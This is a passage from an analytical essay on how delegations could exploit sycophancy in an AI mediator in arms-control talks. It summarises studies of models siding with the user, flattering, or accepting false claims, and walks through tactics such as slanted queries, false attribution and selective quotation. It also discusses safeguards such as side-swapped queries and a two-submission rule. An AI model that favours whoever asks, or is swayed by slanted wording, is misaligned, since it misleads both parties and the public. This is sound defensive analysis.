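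A mediator that overcorrects by favouring the party that isn't in the room is still biased, and a delegation that discovers the bias can exploit it by attributing its own claim to its opponent. A's delegation might write, "B's technical staff have told us informally that satellites would catch most violations. Our own experts are less sure." Because the argument seems to come from B, the mediator may give it more weight, and it supports the smaller number of inspections that A wants. Unlike the slanted query, this requires a lie, unless B's staff really did say something like it. It would work best for claims the mediator cannot check. A claim that B wants only 14 inspections would probably fail, because B's opening demand of 28 is on file.

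Ben Natan and Tsur did not test false attribution as a tactic, and neither did Klem and Peters, Parikh, or Seo and colleagues. The users in the betting experiment never misreported whose claim was whose, and the models had no record to check the users' accounts against. The nearest evidence is the table, which suggests that false attribution would have helped with two of these superseded models and backfired with the other two. A delegation would first have to find out which kind of model it was dealing with, perhaps by asking it to settle a few disputes whose answers the delegation already knew.

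### Which facts are left out

Changing a query's voice, tone or order leaves the evidence the same, so an unbiased mediator would give the same answer. Leaving out the storage halls, however, changes the evidence, so even a model with no sycophancy might reply to the slanted query that 14 is reasonable, which it may well be on the facts given. A careful mediator would notice the gap and ask what the satellites cannot detect.

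The closest evidence on whether models ask such questions comes from legal advice. In *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 26 models acted as lawyers interviewing a new client. For each of 461 real cases from Chinese and American courts, legal experts wrote two versions of the facts, one as the client believed them and one as the court found them. Another language model played the client and knew only the client's version. The lawyer model could question the client for up to ten exchanges before writing a memo on the case. A panel of models then compared the interview and the memo with both versions, and human experts agreed with a sample of the panel's decisions 95.5% of the time.

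The best performer, GPT-5.5, included 84% of the relevant facts in its memos but handled only 58% of them correctly in light of the court's findings. It asked 58% of the follow-up questions the experts considered necessary. Claude Opus 4.7 covered 73% of the facts and asked 36% of the questions. Zhang and colleagues see a gap between covering the facts and handling them correctly as a sign of sycophancy, because it can mean that the model accepted the client's account without testing it.

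In one dispute over performance pay, the client believed that the employer had underpaid wages, and Claude Opus 4.6 built its analysis on that theory without first establishing whether any contract or company policy entitled the client to the bonus. Its memo covered 95% of the facts, and every claim in it had support in the interview, but it handled only 10% of the facts correctly and resolved none of the legal issues that the experts had listed. A reader who didn't know the court's findings could easily have mistaken the memo for careful work.

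Models can also err in a client's favor when the client says little. In a case about an online report and a photograph, the client gave short, evasive answers about whether the photo was masked and where the report had come from. Kimi K2.6 filled the gaps with assumptions that helped the client, treating the report as fabricated and the person in the photo as identifiable. More generally, models did worse with withdrawn or deferential clients than with cooperative ones. Clients who argued back reduced performance much less. A delegation might therefore gain by answering the mediator's questions briefly and politely, and letting it fill in the rest.

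But this evidence is indirect. A lawyer is supposed to work for the client, although a memo that misjudges the case doesn't help the client. The simulated clients believed their own stories and weren't hiding facts as a strategy. The experiment also never had the same model interview the opposing party, so poor legal reasoning could explain some of the low scores. Unlike these lawyers, a mediator also hears from B, which has a strong reason to bring up the storage halls. That helps only if the mediator uses what B has told it when it answers A, and B may have told it in confidence.

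### From cat names to treaties

None of these experiments used a mediator with two principals or told the model to be neutral between two parties. They measured choices between answers or the quality of a memo, not how far a recommended number moves. The drop from 16 inspections to 14 is an illustration, and a real mediator's recommendation might change by less, by more or not at all.

How well the findings apply to mediation depends partly on the kind of question. Asking what a treaty clause says is similar to asking a trivia question, since the answer can be checked. In Seo and colleagues' experiment, larger models were better at keeping a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one, though the improvement levelled off above roughly ten billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A capable mediator that has the treaty text should therefore be fairly hard to sway on such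 questions.

The question of whether 14 inspections would be reasonable is closer to a personal dilemma. Seo and colleagues also found that models gave up correct answers most often on the questions that were hardest for them. If that pattern extends to matters of judgement, the mediator's assessments of fairness will be easier to influence than its statements of fact. A delegation would also most like to quote the assessments of fairness.

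The seriousness of the subject may not offer much protection. Half of the decisions in Parikh's experiment were matters of taste and half were consequential choices, such as whether to buy or rent a home, and the effect of the confident tag did not differ significantly between the two. In the factual experiment, telling a model that its response would be used for a very important project made little difference. An arms-control treaty matters much more than either, but these results give no reason to expect a model to become impartial because the stakes are high.

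Other features of real mediation could weaken or strengthen the effect of wording. A mediator would have submissions from both sides and instructions to treat them equally, which should help. It would also give its reasons, which might include qualifications that a one-word verdict leaves out. But a private session can last for hours, and in the relationship study, models became more likely to accept the user's premises after a single follow-up question.

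Average effects across models also understate what a determined delegation could achieve. It needs only a wording that works on this mediator for this question, and it can try several and keep the most favourable answer. The obvious way to do this unnoticed is to practise on the same underlying model elsewhere, but the results could mislead it. Klem and Peters found that a model that clears both tellers 20% of the time through one channel may do so 45% of the time through another.

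## Making the assessment independent of who asks

Slanting a query helps A's delegation only if the mediator's answer depends on the query's voice and wording. The company that builds the mediator can try to remove that dependence by instructing the model differently, rewriting queries before the model reads them, making the model answer from both sides, having it wait for both parties' accounts, or retraining it. A delegation can get around any one of these measures, but some take much more effort to defeat.

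### Instructions and a critic

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to flatter less. Bergen and Kraus tried this in June 2026 with the pre-mediation system in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*. The system uses four instances of GPT-4o. One estimates the user's priorities and mood, another holds the conversation, a critic approves or rejects each message before the user sees it, and the last writes a summary for a human mediator. In the first study, 20 students talked to the system for eight to ten minutes and 18 talked to a professional mediator to prepare for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests.

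The system affirmed the student in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. Students rated how much each issue mattered to them, from 1 to 5, before and after the session. The ratings rose by 0.20 on average after a session with the system and fell by 0.36 after one with a human. A party that cares more about every issue has less to trade, so Bergen and Kraus took the rise as a sign that the students were becoming less willing to compromise.

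The critic had rejected only 2.6% of the messages. It judged them one at a time, and each piece of praise looked harmless on its own. For a second study, the researchers told the conversational model to limit its affirmation, challenge vague answers, and ask questions such as "What if your roommate sees this completely differently?" They also gave the critic stricter criteria and let it issue warnings. With 22 new students, affirmation fell to 16.8%, and the critic objected to 22.2% of messages.

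The two versions ran in separate small studies, so differences between the groups of students could explain some of the drop. The results for the revised version do not include the importance ratings, so it is unclear whether less praise made anyone more flexible. Students' trust in the mediator rose by 0.41 points, compared with 0.67 in the first study, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant. Results from a quarrel between roommates also may not apply to arms-control negotiations.

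A bigger problem here is that affirmation is a matter of tone. The system had instructions to ask questions and offer no solutions, so the study could not show whether its judgement leaned towards the student. A mediator could stop complimenting A's delegation and still answer 14. A cooler tone does not seem to protect the listener either. The Decoder describes an experiment in which people received sycophantic replies in either a warm or a machine-like style, and the style made no significant difference to how far they thought themselves at fault or how willing they were to resolve the conflict.

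Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured the lean itself. They took 500 debatable yes-or-no questions and added a remark from the user that leaned one way or the other but contained no new facts. Their score compares how often a model says yes in the two cases:

*S* = log₁₀ [ P(yes, when the user leans towards yes) / P(yes, when the user leans towards no) ]

A score of zero means the remark made no difference. At 0.3, the model answers yes about twice as often when the user wants a yes, and at 1, ten times as often. A negative score means the model's answers shift away from what the user wants.

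The researchers then told six models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. This helped some of them, but it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and made Claude Haiku 4.5 disagree with the user even more. The instruction helped least when the user sounded most certain.

A critic that checks assessments rather than tone might do better, but it is usually another language model reading the same slanted conversation. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) had two or three models debate questions and another model judge their answers. When the debaters disagreed and at least one was right, the judge still chose a wrong answer in 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the debaters and the questions. Deference may not be the main cause, since making the judge more or less sycophantic hardly changed the results, and questions that divide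 the debaters are probably hard. Still, a company would be unwise to rely on a critic to catch the mediator's mistakes.

### Rewriting the query

Software can also remove the slant before the mediator sees it. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute wrote 40 questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta. They turned each question into ten statements that varied in certainty, in the side taken, and in whether they used "I" or "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to every version, and two models scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

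Replies to questions scored close to zero on that scale. Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, and highest when the user wrote "I am convinced that". The researchers then turned the statements back into questions. When a separate model did the rewriting and passed on only the question, the odds that a reply would score above any given level fell by an estimated factor of about five. When the answering model rewrote the statement itself, the odds fell by a factor of 2.6. Telling the model to answer "without being sycophantic" reduced them by a factor of only 1.9.

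Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" had a much smaller effect, lowering the odds by a factor of about 1.3. This is a reason not to rely on changing pronouns alone, although the test had no second party whose side the model could take.

Some of the benefit of questions may come from how the graders scored replies. A question states no opinion, so the reply has less to agree with or flatter. The queries also asked for personal advice in a single exchange, and most replies scored very low to begin with. Dubois and colleagues say that someone still needs to check whether answers stay accurate after the rewriting.

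A rewriter working on A's slanted query would turn "foreign officers" back into "inspectors" and drop "our bases". But the 14 would stay, because the query already ends with a question, "Is that reasonable?", and the rule that Dubois and colleagues used leaves questions unchanged. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), when a user suggests a short factual answer, almost all of the influence on the model comes from the answer itself and very little from the user's stance towards it. If the same is true of numbers in a negotiation, the rewriter also has to remove the 14 and ask how many inspections would be reasonable.

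When a party wants an assessment of a particular offer, the rewriter has to leave the number in. It can at least add the other side's number and put the two in random order, which would keep A from gaining an advantage by having its number come last.

Masking goes further and replaces the parties' names with labels such as Party 1 and Party 2. There is little evidence on the effect of hiding the narrator. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models sided with the narrator's version of events in 13 of 36 first-person accounts and 7 of 36 third-person ones. They turned the story against the narrator in 3 of the first-person accounts and 6 of the third-person ones. With numbers this small, chance could explain both differences.

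The mediator may also work out who the masked parties are. If Party 1 complains that inspections close its bases, Party 1 is probably the state that wants fewer inspections. In a real negotiation, the weapons and the treaty's history would identify both countries. Masking is also useless if the mediator has just spent an hour talking privately to A's delegation, so a new instance of the model, with no memory of that session, should make the assessment.

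Rewriting a party's account can change the assessment it is meant to protect. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) altered 2,939 personal conflicts in eleven ways and put them to four models. Overall, 12.4% of verdicts changed, but verdicts that nobody was at fault, which a mediator might give often, changed 30.2% of the time. The party whose words the rewriter altered would have grounds to complain.

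### Asking from both sides

The mediator can also answer the query twice, once as if A had asked and once as if B had (a *side-swapped query*). It issues the assessment only if the two answers agree. A delegation can then no longer gain from the mediator's tendency to favour whoever is asking, because that tendency makes the answers disagree.

Let *e* be the number of inspections that the evidence supports, *a* the mediator's lean towards A when A asks, and *b* its lean towards B when B asks. Let *c* be any error that stays the same whoever asks. Since A wants fewer inspections and B wants more,

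answer to A = *e* + *c* − *a*

answer to B = *e* + *c* + *b*

and the gap between them is *a* + *b*. In the example *e* is 16, both leans are 2 and *c* is zero, so the answers are 14 and 18. The gap of 4 tells the mediator to stay silent. A mediator that overcorrects also produces a gap, so the check works without anyone knowing which way the model leans.

Issuing the midpoint would give the correct figure here, 16, but only because the model leans equally towards A and B. If it leaned by 3 towards A and by 1 towards B, the midpoint would be 15.

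The mediator should tolerate a small gap between its answers to the two versions, because a language model can answer the same query slightly differently each time. Suppose its answers to each version follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one inspection, and it withholds an assessment if the gap exceeds one. If it compared a single answer to each version, even an unbiased mediator would withhold 48% of its assessments. If it answered each version ten times and compared the averages, it would withhold only about 2.5%, and would still detect a true gap of four inspections almost every time.

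No one has published figures on how often a mediator withholds its assessment, but experiments on sycophancy give a rough idea. Models given the paired accounts in *ELEPHANT* told both sides they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. The table shows what would happen if a mediator withheld its assessment whenever its answers clashed in this way.

| Measurement | Share withheld |
|---|---|
| Paired accounts, *ELEPHANT* average | 48% |
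| Paired accounts, Klem and Peters, four models through the API | 11% to 82% |
| Paired accounts, Klem and Peters, the same models in their apps | 21% to 45% |
| Bets, Ben Natan and Tsur, four older models | 6% to 36% |

The range for bets is estimated from how often each model backed the user's false claims and how often it backed the friend's. The range is wide because it can't be determined from those rates whether the model misjudged the same bets both times. The figures for paired accounts may be too high if some models are merely reluctant to blame anyone, or too low because they leave out cases where the model blamed both tellers.

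Three of the four models that Klem and Peters tested through the API would have withheld between 11% and 22% of their assessments. Delegations could probably accept that. A mediator that withheld 82% would hardly be worth consulting, but the parties would at least find this out before relying on it.

An alternative that takes less work is to have the model imagine the swap. Bhalla and Gligorić gave their models ten worked examples. In each one, the model considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, then what it would answer if it ignored the user, and then replies. When users sounded moderately confident, Llama's score fell from 0.97 to 0.07, and most of the other models also scored close to zero. The examples usually helped on two other kinds of question too.

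The method failed in places. Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37 with the most confident users, while Claude Haiku fell to −0.37, meaning it said yes less than half as often when the user wanted a yes. The extra steps may also explain part of the improvement, because without the worked examples the models had to answer in a single word. A mediator that answers two separate queries does not have to judge its own impartiality, and its operator can check the gap between the two answers.

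A delegation can get around the swap in two ways. It can reword its query until the answers to both versions happen to agree on a number it likes, so the operator needs to limit repeated queries on the same point. It can also use the check to block an assessment it expects to dislike, by writing a query so partisan that the answers diverge.

### Waiting for the other side's account

Side-swapping does nothing about *c*, the error that is the same whoever asks. Here is A's slanted query with the roles exchanged:

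> We are asking State A to let our inspectors visit its bases 28 times a year. Each visit closes a base for two days, and satellites can already count the missile launchers at most sites. State A has settled on 14. Is that reasonable?

B's delegation would never have written this, because it leaves out the storage halls. The mediator may well answer in both versions that 14 is reasonable. Since the answers agree, it issues the assessment, and A gets its favourable number. Rewriting wouldn't help either, because a rewriter can only work with the facts it receives.

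A false or exaggerated fact would survive in the same way. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models factual questions, each with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it was merely the user's belief. A user's report that a lookup tool had returned the answer swayed most of the models nearly as much as the tool's own output. If A's delegation writes that a technical database rates satellite coverage as complete, the mediator could believe it whichever side seems to be asking.

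The remedy is for the mediator to withhold evaluative judgement until both parties have made submissions. B will bring up the storage halls and dispute the database because doing so helps its case. This *two-submission rule* copies what arbitrators already do, and it relies on the opponent's self-interest rather than the mediator's suspicion.

The mediator still has to compare the two accounts properly. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) offers a way to sort their claims. Two statements conflict if they address the same specific point and one person could not assert both without contradiction. They overlap if they address the same point and both can be true. The remaining claims appear in only one account, and the mediator should put these to the other side before judging. In the example, A would have to say whether it accepts that satellites cannot see inside the storage halls.

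A model that sees both sides can still favor one. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models received conflicting demands from two people with equal authority. They followed one person's demand and dropped the other's in 45% of responses, and compromised in 30%. The two positions won about equally often overall, but the balance varied widely between conflicts. In one between a buyer and a seller, 48% of responses sided with the buyer and 14% with the seller.

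An assessment can be independent of who asks and still be unfair. A mediator could favour buyers in general, or have a standing preference for fewer inspections or for more. A side-swapped query won't reveal such a bias, because it stays the same whoever asks. The parties would therefore need to test the model on similar disputes with known answers before adopting it.

If the mediator must wait for both parties' accounts, a party that expects to come out badly can block the assessment by submitting nothing. To prevent this, the parties can agree in advance on a deadline after which the mediator may assess the one account it has, provided every copy of the assessment is marked as based on only one party's account. Neither party should see the other's account before submitting its own, or it can tailor its account to what the other submitted.

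### Training and steering

Developers can also address the cause of sycophancy during training. If the training score is roughly accuracy plus *b* × agreement, they want to reduce *b* to zero. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), an early attempt, trained Google's PaLM models further on artificial examples. Afterwards the models repeated the user's opinion less often, including on questions without a correct answer. The training worked best when the researchers first removed examples containing claims the model could not judge for itself.

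Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the training reward into five parts, including separate parts for resisting pressure and for staying faithful to the context. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained. It also fell by up to 17 points on a test in which the user hints at an answer, a kind of pressure the training had not included. This is encouraging because a delegation will look for wordings that the developers never trained against, and Parikh's results suggest it could find them in current models.

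Steering changes the model's internal activity while it writes, without retraining it. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, had a model rewrite its answers in steps, from strongly opposed to the user to strongly sycophantic. They looked for internal features that grew steadily stronger as the answers became more sycophantic, then switched them off or pushed against them. This made Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, less sycophantic than an anti-sycophancy instruction or either of two older steering methods did. But the test left out the part of *ELEPHANT* closest to a mediator's job, which covers whether a model takes the user's side in a conflict.

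Making a model less sycophantic may also make it less likely to agree when agreement is justified. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model playing the user's casual friend agreed with the user 93% of the time on topics prone to sycophancy. Without the friendly role it agreed only 5% of the time, mostly because it declined to endorse either view. Steering the model against sycophancy in that neutral setting cut its agreement with true facts from 100% to 70%, while in the friendly setting the loss was only 3%. A mediator already works in a neutral role, so steering would have less sycophancy to remove and could suppress more justified agreement.

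Shapira and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in current models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, even though half of the suggestions were correct, while Sonnet adopted it 98% of the time. Telling models not to defer to the user also made them less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. In two small open models, deleting 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy, out of billions, also made the models worse at accepting corrections.

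This matters for the two-submission rule, which achieves nothing if the mediator ignores the second submission. Suppose it has privately settled on 14 after reading A's account, then hears from B about the storage halls. If it stays near 14, each delegation has a reason to submit first. The mediator should therefore form no view until it has both accounts.

These experiments used factual questions, and Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that deferring on facts and taking the user's side in a conflict share a mechanism. The trade-off might not apply to judgements of fairness, but in that case training on factual questions might do little to make those judgements more impartial. Safeguards that act on the query look safer for now. When Bhalla and Gligorić added real evidence to the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to that evidence while imagining the opposite suggestion.

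### Can a blind mediator still prepare a party?

One objection is that these safeguards would ruin the private session. To prepare A for the talks, a mediator has to know that it is talking to A, what A cares about and which parts of A's case are weak. Bergen and Kraus's system estimated students' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did, with a typical error of 0.61 against 0.95, but only because it knew whose preferences it was estimating. A mediator that refused to give any evaluation would also be much less able to reduce A's overconfidence.

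The objection applies to preparation but not to assessments. A company can divide the work between two instances of the model. One is told who A is, talks to A in private and asks hard questions. The other has no contact with either delegation and assesses only the two submissions, with the queries rewritten and the sides swapped. The first can still test A's confidence without naming a number, for example by asking how A would answer someone who brought up the storage halls.

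A loses the chance to get a neutral's opinion of its position before B has submitted, which may be when that opinion would be most useful. A can still ask its own adviser, though the adviser may flatter it too. For two states that distrust each other, this seems an acceptable loss, because an early opinion based on one side's account is also the easiest to exploit.

It is harder to keep the private instance from giving assessments by accident. In a typical exchange that Bergen and Kraus published, a student says they don't want to dust or vacuum, and the system replies, "That's reasonable as a preference." The reply is a pleasantry before some advice, but a delegation that received the same sentence about 14 inspections could quote it as the mediator's assessment. The operator would have to screen the private instance's messages for judgements as well as praise, and keep the private instance's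 summaries away from the instance that makes the assessments.

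## Quoting the mediator in public as a neutral endorsement

A favourable assessment is most useful to a delegation when other people hear about it. Suppose A's foreign minister tells reporters that the neutral mediator both states chose considers 14 inspections a year reasonable. The quotation is accurate, but the minister leaves out the slanted query and the mediator's earlier answer of 16. This is *selective citation*, which means publishing a favourable assessment while withholding the query, the other answers, or both.

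B's delegates can guess what happened, because the same mediator gave them 18. A's voters, B's parliament and other governments have never used the mediator, and they have to decide how much one sentence from a neutral mediator should change their minds.

### What a hand-picked answer is worth

Take a listener who thinks A's position is equally likely to be fair or unfair. Suppose the mediator gives a favourable assessment 80% of the time when a position is fair and 40% of the time when it isn't. (These rates are invented for the example.) If A asked once, in neutral words, and would have announced the answer whatever it was, Bayes' rule gives

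P(fair | favourable) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67

so the listener's belief should rise from 50% to 67%.

Now suppose A asks five times in private and quotes a favourable answer if it gets one. If the answers are independent, a fair position fails to produce any favourable answer only 0.2⁵ of the time, or 0.03%. An unfair position fails 0.6⁵ of the time, or about 8%. A therefore has something to quote in 99.97% of cases if its position is fair and in 92% if it is unfair:

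P(fair | quotation) = 0.9997 / (0.9997 + 0.9222) ≈ 0.52

The minister says the same sentence in both cases, but in the second the listener learns almost nothing from it, because A would nearly always have found an answer to quote.

| Private queries | A can quote something if fair | A can quote something if unfair | Listener's belief after the quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 67% |
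| 2 | 96% | 64% | 60% |
| 3 | 99% | 78% | 56% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 92% | 52% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 99% | 50% |

Listeners usually don't know how many times A asked. Someone who thinks one query and five queries are equally likely should end up at about 58%.

In practice, one model's answers are not independent. If the mediator gave the same answer every time, asking five times would be the same as asking once, and 67% would still be right. But a delegation that has found an effective slant doesn't need five attempts. Suppose its wording raises the chance of a favourable answer to 95% for a fair position and 85% for an unfair one. A favourable answer to a single query in those words should raise a listener's confidence that the position is fair only to 53%. Listeners therefore need to know the wording of the query as well as the number of attempts to decide how much weight to give a quotation.

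### When silence should count against a party

Economists have studied selective disclosure since the early 1980s. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modelled a salesman who may conceal facts about his product but cannot misstate them. Buyers assume anything he conceals is bad, so he does best to reveal everything.

Suppose everyone knows that the mediator has graded A's offer from 1 to 10. A would publish a 10, so listeners can infer that an unpublished grade is 9 or less. A would then gain by publishing a 9 too, because listeners would otherwise guess something lower. The same reasoning applies to an 8 and to every lower grade except a 1, which A gains nothing by publishing.

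As Milgrom pointed out, for this to work the buyer must be able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." Nobody outside a private session can verify that a delegation has reported all its queries. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman shows his most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. A headline has room for one assessment, so a careful reader should treat it as the most favorable one A could get.

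In a later model, from *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014), a party runs as many private tests as it likes, paying for each, and hides the failures. The party can still persuade a sceptical decision-maker who insists on enough favourable results, because a party with a weak case fails too often and gives up. But persuasion becomes impossible if the party can show only a limited number of results and either the tests are cheap enough or the stakes are high enough. A minister quoting an AI mediator is close to that situation, because a query costs almost nothing, a treaty matters a great deal, and the news will report only one number.

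When tests are easy to run, parties also have an incentive to run more than they need for their own information, as *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) suggests. *Bayesian Persuasion with Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017), where the party can also design each test, has a more hopeful result. Persuasion succeeds less often when testing is private than when it is public, but the audience receives better evidence because weak evidence no longer convinces anyone. The audience gets this benefit only if it knows to be suspicious.

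A party's silence should count against it more when listeners know it has asked the mediator more times. Suppose the mediator is the same, with no slant. If listeners know that A asked exactly once and A publishes nothing, their belief that A's position is fair should fall from 50% to 25%. If they know that A asked five times and still has nothing to quote, that belief should fall from 50% to 0.4%.

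But a party may have nothing to publish for innocent reasons. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive, so a seller with a bad result can keep quiet and pass for one with no result. A party with a bad assessment could do the same if the mediator withheld assessments whenever its answers conflicted after the two sides were swapped in the query. If the mediator withheld 20% of its assessments regardless of merit, A's silence after one query should lower the listener's belief only to 35%. And if both states have promised to keep assessments confidential, the listener learns nothing from A's silence, because A would keep quiet whatever the answer was.

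### Why people may believe the quotation anyway

These models describe listeners who reason well about what they haven't heard. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a simple laboratory game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld information unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes, which voters rarely get about treaties.

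Flattery from a chatbot can also look like impartial judgement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took that person's side or didn't. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o that had hidden instructions to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. All participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

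| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, replies labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

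The comparison was between people who were told they were right and people who were told they were wrong. There was no neutral group, so the figures do not show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. In their letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

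In an appendix to their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that 7% of participants in the sycophantic group and 8% in the other group mentioned objectivity or fairness when they wrote freely about the AI (p = 0.18). This is the evidence for the statement in Stanford Report's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* that participants reported both kinds of AI were objective at the same rate. More than nine in ten participants mentioned neither, and they could have thought the AI biased without writing it down. The result is consistent with people failing to notice the flattery, but it does not establish that they rated the two models as equally objective.

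In the experiment with labelled replies, Cheng and colleagues asked participants to rate the adviser's objectivity. Flattery made participants feel more in the right and less willing to make amends, and both effects were stronger among those who thought the adviser more objective. Participants trusted a reply less and rated its quality lower if they believed that an AI had written it, but the label made no significant difference to the flattery's effects. Stating under the minister's quotation that it came from an AI system might therefore do little to reduce its influence.

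The style of the replies may help explain this, since the models rarely told users outright that they were right. Stanford Report describes a user who had pretended to their girlfriend to be unemployed for two years. The reply began, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. A party can easily quote a sentence like that in a press release, because the flattery reads like analysis.

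These participants were the people the AI was flattering, or were imagining themselves in that position, rather than outsiders reading someone else's quotation. The audience most like them is A's own public, which hears a neutral mediator confirm that its country has been reasonable. Cheng and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people judged algorithms fairer when the outcome favoured them. B's public has no such reason to welcome the number, and may conclude that the mediator is biased. A government that mainly wants to strengthen its position at home might accept that reaction.

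### Chatbots quoted in court

In *J.G. v. New York City Department of Education*, the Cuddy Law Firm asked a federal court to make the city pay its fees after its client, a parent, won a dispute over his son's schooling. The firm cited ChatGPT-4 to support its hourly rates. In February 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer called this "utterly and unusually unpersuasive."

The judge's objection would apply to most selective citations. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm had not identified the data behind ChatGPT's conclusions, so he couldn't tell whether the data was real or imaginary. Greenberg Traurig's *Court Rejects Use of ChatGPT-4 as a Cross-Check* says the firm also hadn't explained what it had typed into the chatbot, so nobody could tell whether it had asked a plain question or how often it had asked.

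The firm asked for $113,484 and got $53,050, according to ABA Journal's *Use of ChatGPT to support fee bid is 'utterly and unusually unpersuasive'*. The chatbot was not the only reason for the cut. SuperLawgh's *Court Dismisses ChatGPT-4's Role in Determining Attorney Billing Rates* reprints a passage of the order showing that the firm had offered ChatGPT only as a "cross-check" on other sources, which the judge also found problematic, and that he saw no need to dwell on it. He was also unusually well equipped to assess the firm's use of ChatGPT, because he knew that the lawyers wanted a high figure and he had other evidence of what comparable lawyers earn. A newspaper reader has neither advantage when a minister says that 14 inspections would be reasonable.

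In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, also from 2024, the parties disputed whether James Snell's in-ground trampoline, with its retaining wall and decorative wooden cap, was "landscaping" under his insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom put the question to ChatGPT himself, "as a lark". In a separate opinion, excerpted in EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024), he suggested that courts consider using language models to find the ordinary meaning of words. He proposed them as one aid alongside dictionaries and the usual rules of interpretation, according to ABA Journal's *In concurrence confession, appeals judge says ChatGPT research 'less nutty' than feared*. Lawyers are still debating the idea. In August 2026, Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* described the models as useful but subject to error and bias.

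Newsom had no client to please, but if courts took up his suggestion, the parties would start bringing their own chatbot answers. Lawyers can already choose a dictionary that helps their case, but its definition is the same for every reader. With a chatbot, the insurer's lawyer could ask whether a trampoline is landscaping, and Snell's lawyer could ask whether landscaping includes digging, building a retaining wall and adding a decorative border. Each might get the answer that suited their client, and a judge who saw only the answers would have two apparently neutral authorities in conflict.

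Both cases involved ordinary chatbots that nobody had appointed as mediators. A mediator that both sides have accepted would be harder to dismiss, because A could answer any criticism by pointing out that B had agreed to use it.

### Forbidding quotation

The simplest safeguard is a rule that nobody may quote the mediator. Mediation law already has such rules, but legislators wrote them mainly for courtrooms. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, publishes a model law on commercial mediation that countries can adopt. It bars parties from relying on a mediator's proposals in court, arbitration or similar proceedings. It also bars them from relying on views and suggestions about a settlement, but only those of the parties. The mediator's opinion that 14 inspections would be reasonable is not obviously a proposal, so A could argue that the bar doesn't apply.

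The model law's confidentiality rule is broader. Unless the parties agree otherwise, they must keep all information relating to the mediation confidential, except where the law requires disclosure or they need it to carry out or enforce a settlement. That would cover statements at a press conference. But the model law is for commercial disputes, so two states negotiating over military bases would have to write a similar rule into their own agreement.

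The Uniform Mediation Act, which about a dozen American states have adopted, lets a party keep what anyone said in the mediation out of court cases, arbitrations and legislative hearings. Outside such proceedings, communications are confidential only as far as the parties agree or other law provides. Without a confidentiality agreement, A might therefore be free to quote the mediator to journalists, though not to a legislative committee. The Act also defines a mediator as an individual, so a court might decide that it does not protect conversations with software.

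A contract can close these gaps by covering assessments as well as proposals, and paraphrases as well as quotations. Without both, the minister could still say that "independent analysis" supports 14. Enforcing the contract is harder. A company can sue for breach, but a state may have no court that both sides accept, and a ruling a year later won't undo the effect of the headline.

The penalty therefore needs to work within hours. Both states could authorise the operator in advance to publish all of a side's assessment queries and answers on a point if that side quotes an assessment of it. If A announced 14, reporters would soon have the phrase "foreign officers" and the earlier answer of 16. The threat is weak against a delegation whose log contains nothing embarrassing, but that delegation has less to hide. It is also weak against an anonymous leak, since the operator can't tell who was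 responsible. The operator could then issue a standard statement that neither side has permission to cite the mediator and that any quotation may be incomplete.

### Agreeing on what to publish

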